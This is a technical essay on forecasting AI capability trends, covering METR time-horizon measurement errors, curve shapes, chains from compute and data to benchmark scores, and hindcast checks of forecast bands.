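According to Moss, two straight lines that join around the release of OpenAI's o1 look like a better fit to METR's original graphs than one line. Moss did not fit them because the computation takes so long. This kink suggests that the set of four shapes is incomplete. Comparing the four with each other can't show that they all fit poorly, but limits of acceptability could.

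METR defends its choice of an exponential trend with an older comparison, which used systems from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than either a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped trend, because it has seen no slowdown and small changes in the data can greatly move the ceiling. That is a good reason not to publish one S-curve as the best forecast, but GLUE keeps many versions of a curve when the data don't constrain one of its parameters, in this case the ceiling.

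### Errors in each time horizon

Individual time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws random samples from its tasks and results, recalculates the time horizon for each sample, and reports the middle 95% of the estimates. The intervals therefore reflect which tasks METR happened to include, but not errors in the human times or in the form of the success curve.

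Alexander Barry investigated those other errors in a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The task set had about 230 tasks, the shortest taking one second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. Barry tried 11 alternatives to METR's S-shaped success curve. Some gave every system the same slope, some allowed for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and some used no formula and averaged results across tasks of similar length. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading system, the 50% time horizon varied about 1.5-fold across the reasonable methods, and the 80% time horizon varied about twofold.

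METR's curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

The figures for how long each task takes a human are another source of error. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. Guesses are most common for long tasks. A statistician who works with METR wrote in reply to Moss that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who completed them.

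These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, since a task is more likely to be among the longest if someone overestimated its length. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the time horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contained sometimes had no effect on Opus 4.6's time horizon and sometimes raised it by 150%.

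| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Using only the private tasks, which METR has not published, lowered the result by 40%, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few published research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

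Some corrections raise the estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages. This raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's figures are not necessarily too high.

### How errors in the points affect the trend

An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor only moves the date of each threshold, by

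delay = doubling time × log₂(factor)

If all METR's time horizons were too high by a factor of 2.25, the ratio of 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, an exponential trend with a doubling time of 4.3 months would reach each time horizon about five months later.

The dispute over 80% time horizons is a more extreme case. Moss distinguished two definitions, one based on success on a task of average difficulty for its length and the other on success on a random task of that length. For the latest system in the original version of the analysis, the first gave an 80% time horizon of about 110 minutes and the second about 5 minutes, while METR reported 42 minutes. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's method was closer to the second definition, and Moss withdrew the statement that it matched the first.

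The two definitions differ by a factor of 22, which should delay the linear forecast by 4.3 × log₂ 22, or about 19 months. Moss's linear forecast for an 80% time horizon of 125 years moves by 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034. The quadratic forecast moves by only ten months, because doublings come faster by then.

ErnestScribbler found the same pattern after carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. This supports Kwa's argument that the slope of the trend is better established than any single system's time horizon. For example, the slope hardly depends on whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds.

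Errors that grow with task length are much more serious, because they affect the latest systems most. Barry's noise correction made little difference to the 50% time horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with warning that if METR has misjudged the length of its long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Assigning stronger people to harder tasks could also change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done this.

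Suppose only the last of the five time horizons in the fictional record is too high, by 1.17 doublings, which is the gap between the highest and lowest figures for Opus 4.6. Correcting it lowers the straight line's forecast four years ahead by 1.6 doublings and the quadratic's by 7.3. The quadratic's forecast falls more because the curve fits the lower value as the start of a slowdown and extends that slowdown.

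### Why better measurements may not settle the shape

A precise estimate needs new tasks, because running each system on the same tasks more often adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, 83% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

Systems released at the same time differ in ability because companies have different budgets, methods and luck, so the data would be scattered even if measurement were perfect. This scatter adds to the measurement error and makes a bend in the trend harder for a forecaster to detect.

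A calculation shows how the two compare. Suppose that a company releases 14 systems at equal intervals over three years. Each measurement has a standard error of half a doubling, and the systems' real abilities scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. For n systems released h years apart, the standard error of the bend c in a quadratic is

√(0.5² + 0.4²) / √(h⁴ n(n² − 1)(n² − 4) / 180)

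Here that comes to 0.22. Four years after the last release, uncertainty in the bend alone gives the forecast a 95% interval of ±12.8 doublings.

Measuring every time horizon perfectly would remove the 0.5 and reduce the uncertainty to ±8.0 doublings, still a factor of about 250 in each direction. Waiting 11 months for four more systems, with no improvement in measurement, would reduce the uncertainty for the same date to ±5.6 doublings. The longer record helps so much because a bend in the curve is hard to detect in a short one.

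The calculation assumes that one quadratic describes the whole period and that the errors are independent. If the trend has kinks, later data may show that the quadratic was wrong rather than narrow the estimate of its curvature. Better measurement still helps when it removes an error that grows with task length, because more attempts and more systems would not remove it.

### Exponential or faster?

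Estimates of the doubling time have fallen. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for METR's November 2026 results.

Two quite different curves could explain this. Progress may have switched once from a slower exponential to a faster one, or each doubling may keep taking less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes time t and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it, n doublings take

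t × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, a thousandfold increase in the time horizon (ten doublings) takes 36 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same increase takes 23 months, and the time horizon would be infinite after 36 months. If each doubling takes 10% more time than the last, the increase takes 57 months. Kwa reports that changing the equivalent parameter in AI Futures' model can move the model's date for the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and says there is little data to set this parameter.

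The recent figures fit a single switch to faster growth fairly well. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, estimated growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months also works out to about tenfold a year, so the pace in November looks much the same. But the two estimates cover different periods and tasks, so their agreement is only weak evidence against continuing acceleration.

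Acceleration also has a plausible cause, since AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI. METR studied this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Outsiders can check this only in part, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

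On the other side, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. Both arguments are about causes, so a forecaster who accepts either is using information that isn't in the time horizons. GLUE allows this if the forecaster states the argument as a reason for admitting a shape or giving that shape more weight.

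The choice of measure can also change the shape. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a different time horizon, the longest task on which a system is more reliable than the people METR tested. Write the log-odds of success as a − bx for the AI system and A − Bx for people, where x is the logarithm of task length. METR's 50% time horizon is at x = a/b, and the human-relative one is where the two lines cross:

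x = (a − A) / (b − B)

As the AI's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point grows without limit. If a − A is 2 and x counts doublings from one minute, halving the gap in slopes from 0.4 to 0.2 moves the crossing from 32 minutes to about 17 hours, and halving it again to 0.1 moves the crossing to about 17,500 hours. Steady improvement in the slope is therefore enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth in this measure.

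The analysis compared exponential and hyperbolic trends using Akaike weights, which are higher for models that fit closely with few parameters. For METR's 50% time horizon, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola. For the human-relative time horizon, they were 0.01 and 0.99. According to the post, the weights depend heavily on which systems are included, and this comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. METR has said that it did not give its human participants good incentives to finish long tasks, so the human line may be too low.

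Task difficulty does not rise evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for a curved relationship between the two and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They warn that another flat or steep stretch could lie beyond the current tasks. In a flat stretch, the time horizon would jump while the underlying ability rose at its usual pace, and nobody could have predicted the jump from past data.

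### When systems outgrow the tasks

In January METR increased the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the ratio between the ends of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from about 11 to about 4. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the interval was wide again for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its time horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a ratio of about 12. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

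METR warned about figures above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The record also has gaps, since METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 that summer. After the November update, Faisal, citing The Information, wrote that systems including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week.

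When a system solves almost every task, the measurement is saturated. The results rule out a short time horizon but don't show whether the horizon is long or very long. A GLUE forecaster should then set a lower limit of acceptability for that system's time horizon, but no upper limit.

In the five-point example, limits of ±0.3 doublings around every observation gave the quadratic a band from 11.5 to 20.6 doublings four years ahead. If the last system had saturated the tasks, so that only its lower limit remained, the band would run from 11.5 to 26.2. Losing that one upper limit raises the upper edge from about 27,000 hours to about 1.3 million. If the last two or three systems had saturated the tasks, the range the forecaster allowed for the bend might well determine the upper edge.

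Writing longer tasks can restore the upper limit, but people rarely have time to complete such tasks under test conditions, so more of the human completion times have to be guessed. Cotra also doubts that time horizons remain meaningful beyond a few weeks of work. A month-long software project can usually be split into parts that several people work on at once, so a system that can manage 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. If so, it would matter little whether a curve reaches a time horizon of 125 years in 2029 or 2032.

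Evaluators can turn to other evidence instead. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also ran a small number of its own tests. Such an assessment may be sound, but it doesn't supply another point for the same curve. Adding it to the trend would also count the same evidence twice, because the assessment was partly based on the trend.

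In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, systems had to design new evaluations for METR, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. A forecaster who averages such tasks with coding tasks could produce an apparent slowdown just by changing the mix, so the two kinds of task need separate curves.

Even for coding alone, joining results from old and new task sets requires an extra parameter for the shift between them. Results from systems that METR tested on both sets can determine this parameter, as those from 14 systems did in January. Without that overlap, a higher result on the new tasks could mean faster progress or easier tasks, so it would not help in choosing between a straight line and one that bends.

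## Carrying the band from computing power and data to capabilities

Many capability forecasts combine several trends in sequence. The forecaster predicts how much computing power developers will have on a given date, what loss they will reach with that computing power and the available text, what test scores correspond to that loss, and what a system with those scores could do in real work. Each step is a fitted curve, so each can have its own collection of behavioural fits.

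GLUE is simple to extend to the chain. A computer draws one behavioural fit for each link, favouring those with more weight, and feeds each link's prediction into the next. This gives one forecast of capability, and thousands of repetitions give a band. It is harder to decide which fits to accept where data are scarce, and whether the fits for different links can be drawn separately.

### Computing power

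Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated for the research group Epoch AI (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Over three years, sixfold annual growth multiplies computing power by 216 and 2.5-fold growth by about 16, so a three-year forecast that extrapolated the 2023 rate would be about 14 times too high if the later rate continued.

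The choices of quantity and period both matter. The table uses growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, except for total capacity, where it uses an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

| Quantity and period | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold each quarter, 2023 | about 6-fold | 216-fold |
| Chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| Total capacity of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 36-fold |
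| Compute used to train a leading language model, since 2020 | 5-fold | 125-fold |

A scaling law takes training compute as its input. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while, because developers can use a larger share of the world's chips and train each model for longer, but both have limits. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, or 46-fold over three years, unless developers added chips faster.

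Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow no faster than the world's supply.

Spending also limits growth in computing power. According to Epoch AI, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, so sixfold annual growth in computing power would need spending to grow about fourfold a year, or 65-fold in three years. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that capital spending by five large technology companies should exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than their operating cash flow for the first time. Sixty-five times that is $52 trillion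 a year, around half of the world's present economic output. For 2.5-fold annual growth, the same calculation gives about $3.8 trillion. These estimates are crude, because capital spending also pays for buildings and power, but they are accurate enough to rule out a return to sixfold annual growth lasting three years.

A curve with only the date as its input can't rule this out, because it doesn't include prices or budgets. The forecaster can instead multiply separate trends in spending, performance per dollar, developers' share of chips and length of training, and reject any draw that breaks a limit on one of them. Slower growth is harder to exclude. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Because the data are so ambiguous, the accepted curves should include some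 that keep slowing.

### The supply of text

Computing power is of limited use for pretraining without text to train on. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per weight, training once on 300 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. The compute needed rises with the square of the amount of text, so the tenfold interval for the stock becomes a hundredfold interval for the compute at which text runs out. If compute grows fivefold a year, the two ends of that interval are almost three years apart.

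Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the standard result, from 2023, that up to about four passes are almost as good as training on new text, that further passes bring worthwhile gains up to about 16, and that gains end at about 40. The 2023 law replaces D in the scaling formula with a smaller "effective" amount of text, in which each repeated token counts as some fraction of a new one.

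Under an effective-data law, another pass over the same text can never make a model worse. In practice, too many passes cause overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training text and predicts new text less well. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 to 361 million weights for up to 16 passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss. The effective-data law cannot reproduce this with any parameters, so a GLUE forecaster who set reasonably tight limits of acceptability would reject the whole family.

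Chai and Xiong instead add a penalty to the loss. For R passes over U tokens of text by a model with N weights, they find

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)N/U

The extra loss is measured in bits per byte of text, relative to a model trained on the same number of tokens with none repeated. For a model with 300 million weights and a billion tokens, four passes over the data add about 0.02 and 16 passes add about 0.10. A scaling law with a penalty of this kind fitted all 175 of their runs with a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for the effective-data law. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) also found that a formula with an explicit overfitting term generally fitted best.

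Chai and Xiong predict that, with a fixed stock of text, extra compute is best used to both enlarge the model and make more passes over the text, until loss stops improving at five or six passes. After that, more compute makes the model worse. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, compute rises with the square of the tokens processed, so five and a half passes would raise the useful compute about 30-fold. That would postpone the limit by about two years if compute grows fivefold a year. This estimate extrapolates from models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. It also depends on details that the formula leaves out, such as the order of the repeats. With the same number of passes, splitting the text into blocks and repeating each block before moving on to the next raised the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte.

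Synthetic text, which AI systems write, is harder to allow for because its value depends on which system wrote it and how developers selected it. A forecaster could count each synthetic token as an adjustable number of human tokens. That number needs a wide range, including values above 1, because text written to teach mathematics may be more useful than ordinary web pages for a mathematics test. Synthetic text also affects the next link, from loss to capability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability across model designs and sizes, but only while the pretraining data stay the same.

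### From loss to test scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed 46 tests that another group had given to language models of many sizes. Scores followed a straight line on only 18 of the tests (39%) once the loss was suitably transformed. On the others, scores were too noisy, had no trend, fell as models improved, rose and fell, or stayed near the level of guessing and then rose suddenly.

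Lourie and colleagues found that even a clear trend could depend on which text they used to measure the loss. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same line when loss was measured on web text, but one collection looked much better than the other when loss was measured on code. Trends also differed between research groups. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, rose as loss fell in one group's models but showed no visible trend in another's, because the second group's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

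Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results by leaving loss out. They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion weights, and scored them on 12 benchmarks. For models with the same token ratio, they fitted

−ln S = K/C^h

where S is the score as a fraction, C is training compute, and K and h are fitted separately for each benchmark. The score follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100%. (For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero.) They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much.

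The average error was 4.7% of the score, ranging from 0.6% on SciQ, a science test, to 13.4% on LBPP, a programming test. Krajewski and colleagues also compared direct fits with two-stage fits, which predict a kind of loss from compute and then the score from that loss. In that comparison, the average error was 2.0% for the direct formula and 6.4% and 6.7% for the two versions of the two-stage method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to the second stage amplifying any mistake in the first.

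The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues held the training text and method fixed, chose popular benchmarks, and dropped results less than five percentage points above guessing. They also used an S-shaped curve, which can fit some of the sudden rises that Lourie and colleagues counted as irregular. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on a plain web collection, scores rose clearly above guessing on only eight of the benchmarks. When they let the token ratio vary, the error on held-back models was 6.4%, about the same as for the two-stage fits, although the held-back models differed.

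A forecaster can therefore probably use the direct formula when the benchmark is known and the training method hasn't changed. For a benchmark picked without looking at its past trend, Lourie's 39% is the better guide to how often a simple curve will work. Krajewski's test also covers little more than a year of growth at fivefold a year, and none of the models had been trained with reinforcement learning.

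### Drawing through the chain

A fictional chain of three links shows how the errors combine. A system scores 50% on a test today. Over three years, training compute grows by a factor F between 16 and 125. The loss above its floor falls in proportion to F^(−p), with p between 0.1 and 0.2. The last link makes −ln S proportional to the loss above the floor raised to a power q, with q between 0.7 and 1.4. The predicted score is then

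S = e^(−0.69 × F^(−pq))

One draw might give F = 60, p = 0.15 and q = 1. The loss above the floor then falls to 54% of its present value, and the score rises to 69%.

The lowest values of ln F, p and q give a score of 56% and the highest give 84%, which is the full range of the chain if the forecaster accepts every combination. To get a 90% range, the forecaster draws the three values independently, each evenly on a logarithmic scale, and cuts off 5% of the resulting scores at each end, which leaves 60% to 75%.

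A common mistake is to combine the low ends of every link's 90% range, then the high ends. Here that gives 57% to 82%, which is 25 points wide instead of 15. The chance of a score below 57% is only about 1 in 1,750, because all three links would have to come out low together. The band labelled 90% would contain 99.9% of the draws. If the links contribute equally and independently, the exaggeration grows roughly with the square root of their number, so a chain of four gives a band about twice as wide as it should be.

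The full range can be too wide, because each link may fit its own data acceptably while the combination badly misses past scores. If p is 0.2 and q is 1.4, for example, scores should have risen very quickly with every increase in compute, and the forecaster can check whether they did. Suppose that past scores are consistent only with values of pq between 0.12 and 0.18, whereas the separate ranges allowed values from 0.07 to 0.28. The full range then shrinks from 56–84% to 61–75%. A forecaster who wants to report full ranges should therefore test whole chains against past scores, as well as each link against its own data.

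The chain uses p and q only through their product, which plays the same role as h in Krajewski's direct formula. If neither changes, estimating them separately adds error without improving the forecast. But if developers switch to synthetic text and the relation between loss and scores shifts, only q needs a wider range, and a forecaster who has fitted only h can't widen q separately.

### Links that move together

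Drawing the links independently assumes that a surprise in one link is unrelated to surprises in the others. If the three fictional links always came out high or low together, the 90% range would be the stacked range, 57% to 82%, and the independent range would be much too narrow.

Computing power probably does move together with improvements in training methods, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built this into a model. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and efficiency improves at a rate that settles in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's compute, then

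growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The band is much wider if progress in methods depends on growth in compute than if the two are independent. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods multiply the value of compute by about 3.5 each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, that makes effective compute grow 17.5-fold a year, or about 5,400-fold in three years. If the growth rate of compute halves on a logarithmic scale, to 2.2-fold a year, and methods keep improving at their old pace, effective compute still grows about 480-fold in three years. If the growth rate of methods halves too, it grows only 73-fold. A band that covers both the fast and the slow case for compute therefore spans a factor of 11 if methods improve independently and 73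 if they slow with compute.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. They found that AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

Their evidence for the model is modest. They checked one of its implications on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that a single slope on logarithmic scales explained about 91% of the variation within families. They also assumed that time horizons grow at a constant rate, but the doubling time has since shortened, while OpenAI's computing power grew at a steady rate, about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. The model also leaves out research done by AI systems, which could keep methods improving even if growth in compute slowed. The strength of the connection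 is therefore another uncertain parameter, and a GLUE forecaster can draw it from a range between no connection and full proportionality.

Some dependence between the links makes the band narrower. The faster compute grows, the sooner text runs short and the less each further increase in compute lowers the loss, so a high draw for compute growth should go with a weaker return on compute. Errors in shared data can also cancel. If one model's measured loss is too low, the first link will predict too low a loss, but the second will assign too low a score to that loss. Fitting both links to the same models and keeping the matched pairs preserves this cancellation, but drawing each link separately would lose it.

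### From scores to real work

The last link, from test tasks to work, has the least data. Kwa's note for METR lists several reasons why a time horizon on test tasks may not carry over to work. Time horizons on tasks that involve using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those on software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. Developers can also train on any task that a computer can mark, so benchmarks made of such tasks tend to overestimate performance elsewhere.

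A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at a doubling time of 4.3 months, screen-based work would lag software tasks by about two years if both improve at the same pace. A forecaster could use such a factor as the final link, but nobody has enough paired measurements of test scores and real work to say which values are behavioural. Any range for it is therefore a judgement, which readers can assess more easily if the forecaster gives one band for the test score and a wider one for the work.

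### One curve or several

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared direct and chained forecasts on 38 models from many developers. They fitted each method to older models and predicted the benchmark scores of newer ones. The chained methods first predicted a general measure of capability, either an Elo rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers or a combined score that captures most of the variation across benchmarks. The table gives typical errors for the leading models, in percentage points.

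| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The chain did better in three cases out of four and much worse in the other. Few models were at the frontier, so the smaller differences may be noise. Even so, the pattern differs from what Krajewski and colleagues found, and differences in the data may explain why. They trained all their own models by one method, so compute alone predicted the scores well and a middle step mostly added error. Pimpale's models came from developers with different methods, and only the few frontier models could be used to estimate how scores rose with time. The chain could use all the models to estimate how general capability relates to benchmark scores. An intermediate step is therefore worth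 including if forecasters have measured it on many more systems than the final score, or if its relation to that score is unusually stable.

For forecasts about a year ahead, fitting capability directly against time is probably easier to defend than a chain of models from computing power and data to capability. The direct fit needs the fewest assumptions, and the past record already includes any dependence between chips, methods and text. It is weaker further ahead because it extends the past mixture of causes unchanged, so it cannot account for a new limit on spending or a shortage of text. A chain can, and its band is easier to defend when the forecaster expects such a change, provided that whole chains have passed a test against past scores.

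The forecaster can also build both the chain's band and the direct one. If the chain's band for next year lies well below the direct one, some link in the chain probably omits a cause of recent progress, such as research by AI systems. If the two bands agree for next year but differ by 2030, the gap comes from the limits the forecaster put into the chain, which readers can debate one at a time.

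## Checking the band against later results

A band can contain every past observation and still miss later ones. A hindcast tests for this by fitting the method to early data only and scoring it on the later data.

### Running a hindcast

The forecaster picks a freeze date and discards everything learned after it, including later corrections to old data. METR remeasured older systems on a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and on 3 March it corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. Its current figures for 2025 systems therefore differ from those a forecaster had in 2025.

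The forecaster writes down the curve shapes, parameter ranges, score, threshold and kind of band before looking at any later results, because someone who already knows that progress sped up will be tempted to include a curve that bends upwards. Publishing the forecast before the results exist removes this temptation.

A forecaster could run a small hindcast on the fictional record of five time horizons by using only the first four years, when the logarithms were 1.0, 3.2, 4.9 and 7.1, and keeping the efficiency threshold of 0.99. The best straight line rises by 2 doublings a year and predicts 9.05 for the fifth year. The full range of predictions is 8.6 to 9.5 for the accepted lines and 8.0 to 10.1 for the accepted quadratics. Both bands contain the fifth result, 8.8, but the band from the lines is less than half as wide.

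This favours the line for forecasts one year ahead, but it provides almost no evidence about forecasts four years ahead, where a bend matters far more. A hindcast should therefore reach as far beyond its data as the real forecast does, which is difficult when the whole record is only a few years long.

Large records allow a much stronger test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026. They used the earlier generations to estimate a high quantile of the scores that models reached with a given amount of training compute, then checked what share of later models stayed below that boundary. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within 2% of the expected share. In mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept moving up, so an estimate based on older models went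 out of date.

### Coverage and sharpness

A forecaster can always raise coverage, the share of later observations inside the band, by making the band wider. Sharpness, meaning how narrow the band is, has to count as well. For a 90% range, statisticians can combine the two in an interval score:

score = width + 20 × distance between the result and the nearest edge

The interval score for a 90% band is its width plus 20 times the distance from the band to the later result. The distance is zero if the result falls inside, and a lower score is better. A band 2 doublings wide that misses by 0.1 doublings scores 4, which is better than the score of 5 for a band 5 doublings wide that contains the result. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% that the band leaves out, so the formula doesn't work for a full range, because it leaves out nothing and the division would be by zero.

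Coverage is hard to establish from a few results. Even if five later results all fall inside a 90% range, a range with a true coverage of only 55% would also contain all five 5% of the time. Ruling out a true coverage below 90% at the same 5% level takes 29 results in a row inside the range. Both figures assume that the results are independent. Results from AI systems released close together are not, so five of them inside the range may be little more evidence than one.

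A miss can be far more informative. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of a result at least three times as far from the centre as the edge of a 90% range is less than one in a million. Dependence between results doesn't make any one such result more likely. A few results can therefore refute a narrow band if at least one falls far outside it and measurement error can't explain the gap. A few results inside a wide band can't confirm it, because a band that contains almost anything would also have contained them.

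Regression intervals for scaling laws may be much too narrow outside the range of the data. In simulations based on a family of language models called Pythia, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, found that nominal 95% intervals had a joint coverage of only 61% at larger scales. (Joint coverage usually counts a trial as a success only if all its held-out results fall inside, so it is a strict test.)

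They recommend conformal prediction instead. The forecaster holds back some runs, measures how far the fitted law misses them, and makes the interval wide enough to cover the required share of those misses. In the simulations, a nominal 90% interval built this way had joint coverage of 89.7%. The method needs at least nine held-back runs for a 90% interval, and its guarantee fails if the law misses future runs by more than it missed the held-back ones.

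### A scaling law tested 300 times beyond its data

Delphi is a suite of language models that Marin, an open research project, trained to test scaling laws. The largest has 25 billion weights and took 10²³ operations to train. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team fitted a scaling law to runs of up to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations and used it to register a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

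Some of that accuracy was probably luck. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the team's forecasts missed by 0.018 on average over seven held-out runs: three at 10²¹ operations, three at 10²² and the one at 10²³. For a loss between 2 and 3, an error of 0.2% is about 0.005. If both sources refer to the same loss, the forecasts for the six smaller runs were off by about 0.02 on average, four times as much, even though those runs were much closer to the team's data.

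Using the same 81 small runs, other methods gave very different predictions. The standard five-parameter formula had an average error of 0.149 on the seven held-out runs, about eight times that of the team's law. *Meta Models* also tested a general-purpose network that learned to correct the formula's errors from the settings of each run. The network's error averaged 0.009 but was 0.032 on the largest run.

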